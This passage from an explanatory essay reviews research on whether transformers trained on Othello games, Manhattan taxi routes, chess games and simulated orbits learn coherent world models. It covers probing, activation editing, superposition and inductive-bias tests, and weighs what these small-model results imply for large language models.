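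Many of the models also became very unreliable once games passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models do not track the board in a general way. However, transformers of this type learn a separate set of numbers for each place in a sequence, and the numbers for later places had never been trained. This could cause errors even in a model that tracks the board correctly.

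### Directions through Manhattan

The same problem arose with the taxi model, which was trained on routes through a city with a known street map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", but not the intersections along the way.

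Separate transformers trained on shortest routes, on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and on random walks nearly always predicted a legal next turn. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination.

Legal moves are a weak test of whether a model tracks the board, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simple game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

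Their own tests use longer sequences. These tests rely on a 1950s theorem, which implies that two states of such a system differ only if some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. In the taxi model, a state is the current intersection together with the destination.

The *compression* test uses pairs of different routes to the same state, after which the same continuations should be possible. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the model gave every step at least 1 per cent probability after the second. The pair failed if any step fell below that threshold.

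The *distinction* test takes routes to two different states. Let B be the shortest continuations that are possible from the first state but not from the second, and let A₁ and A₂ be the continuations the model accepts after each route. The test's recall is

|B ∩ (A₁ \ A₂)| / |B|,

which is the share of real differences that the model recognises. Its precision is the share of the differences the model makes that are real. Vafa and colleagues also ran both tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT.

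| Model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model's score depends heavily on the 1 per cent threshold. At 0.01 per cent, compression rises to 0.79 and distinction recall stays at 0.97. At one in a million, compression reaches 0.99, but recall falls to 0.11 because the model then accepts almost anything. The other two taxi models do badly at every threshold.

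The researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes between random points and kept the real streets wherever a route followed them. Where the model made an impossible turn, they added a street to allow it, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue for longest. The resulting map had many streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, the map they drew looked much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's errors were not random and that its map was incoherent.

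They also forced the models to take detours. Replacing 1 per cent of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones cut its success rate from 99 to 69 per cent. The random-walk model still succeeded 97 per cent of the time when half of its turns were replaced this way, but only 51 per cent of the time when an adversary replaced three-quarters of them with the legal turns to which the model gave the lowest probability.

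### Inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same 48-layer random-walk model. They gave each intersection its own direction by averaging the activations over many visits to it. On new rides, they took the taxi to be at the intersection whose direction was closest to the model's activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

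Vafa and colleagues had already decoded the taxi's position from this model with 99 per cent accuracy, so Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses it. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but needed different moves to reach it. When the taxi reached the first intersection, they subtracted the direction representing it from the model's activations and added the direction representing the second. The model then chose the move that was right for the second intersection in 93 per cent of 200 test cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time when they used random intersections. Over all the cases they could test, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of intersections.

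They tested the streets by adding the direction that represents an intersection to the model's activations, giving the model a move, and checking which intersection's signal grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. A linear probe identified the next intersection correctly 89.2 per cent of the time, even when the move started from intersections that were not used to fit the probe.

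The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a pair of directions in the activations that encodes which way the destination lies. Turning the compass made the taxi drive in the new direction. With the compass removed, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23 per cent of distant destinations, down from 94 per cent. The model's ability to follow the streets is therefore partly separate from its ability to find a destination.

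The model drove through walls despite having this map because the directions that represent different intersections overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. They overlap because the model has to represent about 4,500 intersections in activations of 1,600 numbers, and nearly all of the differences between intersections lie in only 244 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 48 degrees, and the cosine of 48 degrees is 0.67. If the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 500, the neighbour's signal is 335, and the true one leads by 165. If the true signal drops to 170, its lead shrinks to 56. The fluctuations that Beckmann and colleagues measured are typically between 50 and 90, enough to put the wrong intersection ahead. The model then makes a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but may be impossible where the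 taxi is.

Such mix-ups are often harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. (Keyon Vafa and colleagues had reported in 2025 that sequence models, including Othello models, tend to group states by their legal moves.) The model can also recover from them, since it works out its position partly from its record of earlier positions.

The signal is weakest late in a ride when the destination is still far away. Training rides hardly ever reach that situation, because their destinations are typically 9 moves from the start, compared with 32 in the map reconstruction. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1 per cent of training rides and 5.4 per cent of test rides, but accounted for 57 per cent of the test's illegal moves.

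### A wrong map or a lost driver

The reconstruction could not show whether the model had an inaccurate map or had misidentified the current intersection, because it drew a false street for every impossible turn. A driver with an accurate map also tries to make impossible turns after mistaking one corner for another. The comparison with random errors did not rule out this kind of mistake, because confusing one intersection with a particular other one is not a random error and can distort the reconstructed map more than random errors do.

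The compression test had a similar problem. It was meant to show whether the model treats two routes as leading to the same place, but it mostly measured how long the model could continue a route without making a mistake. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the decoded position at the end of both routes was the correct shared intersection. The failures came later, as the sampled continuations ran on into long, unfamiliar rides. When the researchers kept the routes the same and only moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

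Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated. It solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but passed the compression test only 21 per cent of the time. Here too, the answers alone don't show whether it lacks a coherent picture of the seating or has one and applies it unreliably.

Decoding has the opposite weakness. A score of 99 per cent on ordinary rides did not reveal that about a fifth of the long routes would fail. When Beckmann and colleagues repaired the model's position by adding the correct one after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Success on detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so some of the remaining failures must have other causes. Two smaller models trained on random walks did better on detours, at about 78 per cent. Their maps were not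 clearly better, but they lost track of their position less often.

Even after the new analysis, Vafa and colleagues' verdict of an incoherent map still seems right for the other two taxi models. By the same measure, only 13 per cent of intersections were reliably decodable in the shortest-route model and 17 per cent in the one with traffic. Moving the encoded position worked for about 15 and 17 per cent of intersections, compared with 94 per cent in the random-walk model. Both models had a working goal compass. A fitted probe had found the right intersection over 90 per cent of the time in each, so they contain some information about position, but they do not seem to use it much.

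*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the contrast between Othello and Manhattan to the training data, arguing that models recover as much structure as their data require. Someone who always takes the shortest route never needs to know what lies beyond a wrong turn, while a random walker does. In the taxi case, the type of route matters more than model size, since the models trained on random walks and on routes with traffic were equally large, though the random walks supplied almost three times as many tokens. The Othello comparison is less clear, because the random version was trained on nearly 180 times as many games as the championship version. In chess, random games did not produce a sound model either.

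Ordinary text is more like championship games and shortest routes than random walks, because people write what they consider worth saying and rarely describe every wrong turn. A language model may therefore have good maps of subjects that writers approach from many directions, but only rough maps of other subjects.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

A model can also outdo its training data without having a better map. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that *low-temperature sampling* can make this possible. Sampling at temperature T replaces each move's probability p with

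p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T),

where the sum covers all moves. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures favour the most likely move.

Suppose that in some chess position, 60 per cent of players find the good move and 10 per cent make each of four different mistakes. A model that predicts them perfectly gives the good move a probability of 0.6, and at temperature 1 it makes mistakes as often as they do. At temperature 0.5 it plays the good move 90 per cent of the time (0.36 / 0.40), and at 0.2 almost always. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, in which their separate mistakes cancel out. The model can therefore play better than any one of them without containing any idea about chess that they lacked.

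The voting still requires some generalisation, because most positions in the middle of a chess game have never occurred before and the model can't count what people played in them. It has to draw on what people played in similar positions, and a representation of the board would help it recognise those.

Averaging over players does not remove a mistake that most of them make. If 60 per cent make the mistake and 40 per cent avoid it, a model trained on their games makes it 69 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5. Testing a chess model on positions like this would show whether it had learned something that those players did not know.

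## Whether a model that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity

A planet circling a star follows one short law, and researchers can simulate as many orbits as they like. Orbits are therefore a good test of whether a model that predicts a sequence almost perfectly has learned the law that produced it. A model could predict orbits without learning the law, since astronomers did so decades before anyone knew it.

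### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His method of prediction is geometric. One fits an ellipse to the planet's earlier positions and works out how far along it the planet will travel next. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

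where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Dividing by the planet's mass gives its acceleration towards the sun, Gm₂/r². Newton's method needs only the last two positions, p₀ and p₁. If observations are a short time Δt apart and **a** is the acceleration at p₁, the next position is approximately

p₂ ≈ 2p₁ − p₀ + **a**Δt².

Without the last term, the planet would repeat its previous step in a straight line. The last term bends its path towards the sun.

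Suppose that Gm₂ is 1 and a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, with an observation every 0.2 units of time. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). The acceleration at (1, 0) is (−1, 0), so the formula gives the next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199). Continuing the circle through the earlier positions gives the same point to three decimal places.

The two methods agree because Newton's law implies that a lone planet moves in an ellipse. But Newton's formulas also apply to the path of a cannonball and the moon's pull on the tides, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) explains. A model trained on lone planets never has to predict either, so its low prediction loss cannot show which method it uses.

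### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed watching how a trained model learns something new. A learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias determines how it guesses. A model that has learned Newton's mechanics should guess functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, which together make up the *state* of a solar system.

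The simplest version of their test uses a world that MIT's article compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move. The model trains on the calls alone, and the state is the pad the frog is on. The researchers flip a coin for every pad to label it 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 call sequences, each with the label of the pad it leads to, and record the copy's predictions for other sequences. They do this 100 times, with new coin flips and a fresh copy each time, and compute two scores:

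R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states)

Here m(x) is a copy's prediction for the sequence x, and the probabilities are taken over all the copies and many pairs of sequences. R-IB measures whether the model *respects* states, and D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* them.

With four pads, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to pad 2, while "right, right" leads to pad 3. A model that tracks the pad always gives the first two sequences the same label, so R-IB is 1. It gives pads 2 and 3 the same label only when their coins agree, which is half the time, so D-IB is 0.5. Both scores are then rescaled so that such a model gets 1 and an uninformative one gets 0. A model that uses only the last call would always give "right" and "right, right" the same label, although they lead to different pads. A model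 that tracks only which moves are legal would always give the same label to sequences that lead to the same pad, but it would not distinguish pad 2 from pad 3, because the frog can go either way from both.

For orbits, the researchers replaced the coin flips with simple functions of the true state. They measured the distance between the model's predictions for two inputs, averaged it over all the fine-tuned copies, and compared it with the same distance for an *oracle*, a learner that receives the true state. If the model generalises from the state, it should make similar predictions for two inputs whenever the oracle does.

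### A different formula for every sample

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had one star and up to ten planets, and the planets did not pull on each other. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide and gave every bin its own token.

The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that repeating each planet's last position would already give an R² of about 0.998, judging by the errors the researchers report. But the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this method's, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

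The model did badly on the inductive-bias probe. Its fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. Given 1 per cent of the true force vectors for our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. An oracle that averaged the forces from the two labelled cases with the most similar true states did well. To study the size of the force, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 solar systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five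 times.

These formulas are weak evidence that the model uses several different laws. All five came from the predictions of a single fine-tuned model, and a search for a formula behind erratic numbers will probably find a different one each time. Planets in the training data had at most a thousandth of our sun's mass, and over that range cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is practically constant at 0.54, so in that case the search found no law. The poor force predictions are better evidence of failure, since they do not depend on the search.

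A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. Mass is therefore nearly impossible to recover from positions, which could make part of the task impossible. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by rescaling the force vectors within each orbit, which removes the effect of mass, and by giving the model two true forces from every test system when they looked for formulas. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its predictions led to F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is not Newton's law.

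Three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly in a small test. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. It was not told that the ten numbers were forces. The models' training text must have stated Newton's law many times, so they either did not recognise that it applied or did not apply it correctly.

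### Legal moves instead of states

Vafa and colleagues ran the coin-flip version of the probe on rows of two to five lily pads and on Othello. They compared transformers with other designs, such as LSTM and Mamba-2, which carry a running summary from one token to the next. The scores were fairly good with two or three pads but fell as the row grew longer. The table gives some of the rescaled scores. The first row is for a transformer trained only on the coin-flip examples, without next-token training.

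| Model | Five pads, R-IB | Five pads, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the trained models nearly always predicted legal moves. On five pads, the transformer had the lowest scores. The other designs had learned from the same data with the same objective, so the transformer's weakness there comes at least partly from its design.

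To find out what the models generalise from instead, the researchers split the pairs of different states by whether both states allow the same legal next moves. The Othello transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the other pairs. Every design showed such a gap in both worlds. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Next-token training rewards this kind of grouping, because telling apart two boards with the same legal moves only helps to predict later moves.

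A model can use the board to choose moves and still not rely on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples, so this result need not contradict the experiments on Othello-GPT, in which changing the encoded board changed the predicted moves. The coin flips may also penalise a model that represents the board well, because they often give opposite labels to two boards that differ by a single disc. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to treat such boards alike, which lowers its D-IB. This would not explain the low R-IB scores, since such a network should make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board.

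Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the probe misses some of what a model learns. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello models on more natural questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. The transformer with next-token training answered this correctly 96 per cent of the time, and the one without it 75 per cent. Next-token training had therefore taught the transformer a lot about the board, even though it lowered the transformer's D-IB. Vafa and colleagues also report, however, that models with better probe scores tended to do better on such questions, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

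### From bins to ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined why the orbit model had failed, starting with the bins. Each bin's token starts training with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones, and the model has to learn their order from the data. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had published. The probe recovered the bins' true positions with an R² of only 0.86. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

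In small models trained on simple waves, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Halving the number of bins reduces the error to about 40 per cent of its former value, and doubling the data reduces it to about 45 per cent. But with 7,000 bins and much more data, the improvement slowed.

A model cannot calculate a force that depends on distance if it cannot work out how far apart two points are. But the probe examined only the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, and the model's predictions were far too accurate for its map to have stayed blurred throughout the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model might also store the map in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

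Liu and colleagues next removed the bins and gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than using bins. Liu and colleagues attributed the problem to small errors that grow as a model predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the model to correct these errors. With the best noise level, models with continuous coordinates beat the best models with bins at every amount of data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than the models with bins when there was a lot of data.

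Even then, whether the transformer used Newton's method depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the length, width and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With just the last two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The transition between these results was gradual as the context length changed. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

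The evidence for the Keplerian model is the more convincing, because nothing in the training data states an ellipse's dimensions and the next position alone does not reveal them. The force is different. Rearranging the formula for Newton's method gives

**a** ≈ (p₂ − 2p₁ + p₀)/Δt².

For any network that receives p₀ and p₁ and predicts p₂ correctly, a linear formula can therefore approximate the acceleration from these three positions. For the circular orbit in the example, it gives 0.997 instead of the true 1. A probe that finds the force may thus be recovering the output that training required, in a different form. This does not explain the whole result, because the approximation is poor when a planet on a very elongated orbit swings sharply around the sun between two observations.

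The star's mass was also the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues did not test stars of different masses, where a model needs at least a third position to work out how strongly the star pulls. They did not change the activations to see whether the network uses the force, and they acknowledge that their probes could not reveal an unknown law.

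Researchers can also recover a physical quantity from a model that has learned the wrong dynamics. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) describes models trained on the voltage and current of a simulated nerve cell. Researchers could recover one of the cell's hidden variables from the models with an R² above 0.99, but the rules by which the learned variables changed over time agreed poorly with the true ones.

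On this data, the models that saw 100 positions predicted future positions more accurately than those that saw two, because they fitted an ellipse to the points, as Kepler did, and a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues got models to learn the force by withholding positions that would have improved the predictions.

### Forces in the original model

The published abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* calls the correct model "impossible to learn" without built-in assumptions of this kind. Work from the same month suggests this is too strong. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-weight transformer and tested whether forces could be read from it without fine-tuning. Forces predicted by a linear probe on a late layer had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces in 50 sets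 of unfamiliar solar systems. The same kind of probe on the raw input reached 0.45. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict forces, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05.

They argue that fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most, and the neurons that changed most became worse at encoding the planet's speed and its distance from the star. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the network could reduce its loss with shortcuts that fail elsewhere. These problems may well explain the bad force vectors for our solar system. They explain the formula experiment less well, because for that experiment Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of systems with stars of many masses.

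The evidence for a hidden law of gravity is incomplete. The probe's predictions were off by about 25 per cent on average, and for Venus the correlation was only about 0.4. The best formula found for the probe's output contained a 1/r² term, but also a sine term that does not appear in Newton's law. As with Liu and colleagues' models, some of the force can be worked out from successive positions.

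Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, which the models predicted poorly, a probe on the frozen networks recovered the gas's energy with a correlation of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, probably because the network learned the task from the new examples.

A probe on a frozen network shows what information the network contains, while the inductive-bias probe shows what the model does with a new task. The second matters more to someone who plans to fine-tune an orbit model on forces, because a representation that disappears during fine-tuning is of little use to them. But they could instead keep the network frozen and train only a linear readout, which would have worked much better here.

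### Where the blame for a failure belongs

The orbit model's failure shows that one combination of data, format, network and test did not produce Newton's law. Vafa told MIT that his team was asking whether models had so far gone from prediction to a world model, not whether they could. The later experiments changed one of these factors at a time and found that several of them affect the result.

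What a model learns also depends on what it has to predict. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, trained models on a simulated robot finger that pushes objects of different stiffness. A model that received touch as an input, but did not have to predict it, contained no linearly readable information about stiffness. Models that had to predict touch did (R² of 0.43 to 0.50), even when they received only images. Predicting up to 16 steps ahead, instead of only the next one, also made positions and speeds much easier to read from the model. A model that fails to learn something from one prediction task may therefore learn it from another.

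A model sometimes fails to learn the rules because its observations do not contain enough information. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested language models by showing them only examples of how a small world behaved and having them write a program for its rules. Their programs got between 33 and 43 per cent of new cases right, and the largest model, with 30 billion weights, did worst. When a model received the rules in words, its program got every case right. The paper concludes that the examples contained too little information, and that well-chosen experiments would help more than a larger model.

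The orbit data have a similar gap, because they include no planets that pull strongly on each other. A planet that no other planet pulls on always traces an ellipse, so a model that fits ellipses has no errors left to correct. If the planets pulled on each other strongly, their paths would not be simple ellipses, and calculating forces would improve the predictions. Training on such systems would be a fairer test of whether learning to predict orbits can lead a model from Kepler's laws to Newton's law of gravity.

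### From small worlds to large models

Unlike the orbit model, a large language model is trained on text that states Newton's law and includes worked exercises about cannonballs, tides and satellites that cannot be solved by fitting an ellipse. The orbit experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a language model has learned the law. They are more relevant to whether it applies the law to unlabelled numbers, which the three models of 2025 mostly did not do.

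A failure in one model carries over to another only if both share its cause. Language models also split numbers into tokens that start out unrelated, so they may represent the distances between numbers imprecisely, especially for numbers that rarely occur in text. They also have long contexts, so when they continue a table of measurements, they may extend the pattern instead of inferring its cause. Researchers can test both predictions on large models. The same condition applies to failures outside small worlds, such as AlphaFold 3's errors on altered binding pockets, which may come from its training data.

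One successful small model is enough to prove that next-token training can recover a board or an addition rule, but it does not show that a large model has recovered the structure of any particular subject. Othello-GPT learned a single game from error-free records, while a large model has to learn thousands of subjects at once from much patchier text, though its size may help.

Conclusions about a small model can also change with further study, as they did for the taxi model when Beckmann and colleagues examined its activations. This is a reason to test whether the conditions that changed a small model's results also matter in large models, rather than assume that the conclusions carry over. For orbits, one could fine-tune an open language model on planets that obey an invented law, such as a force that falls with the cube of the distance, and vary the number format, how many earlier positions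 the model is given and whether the planets attract each other. If the changes that helped the small models also helped a large one, the small models would have been a good guide.
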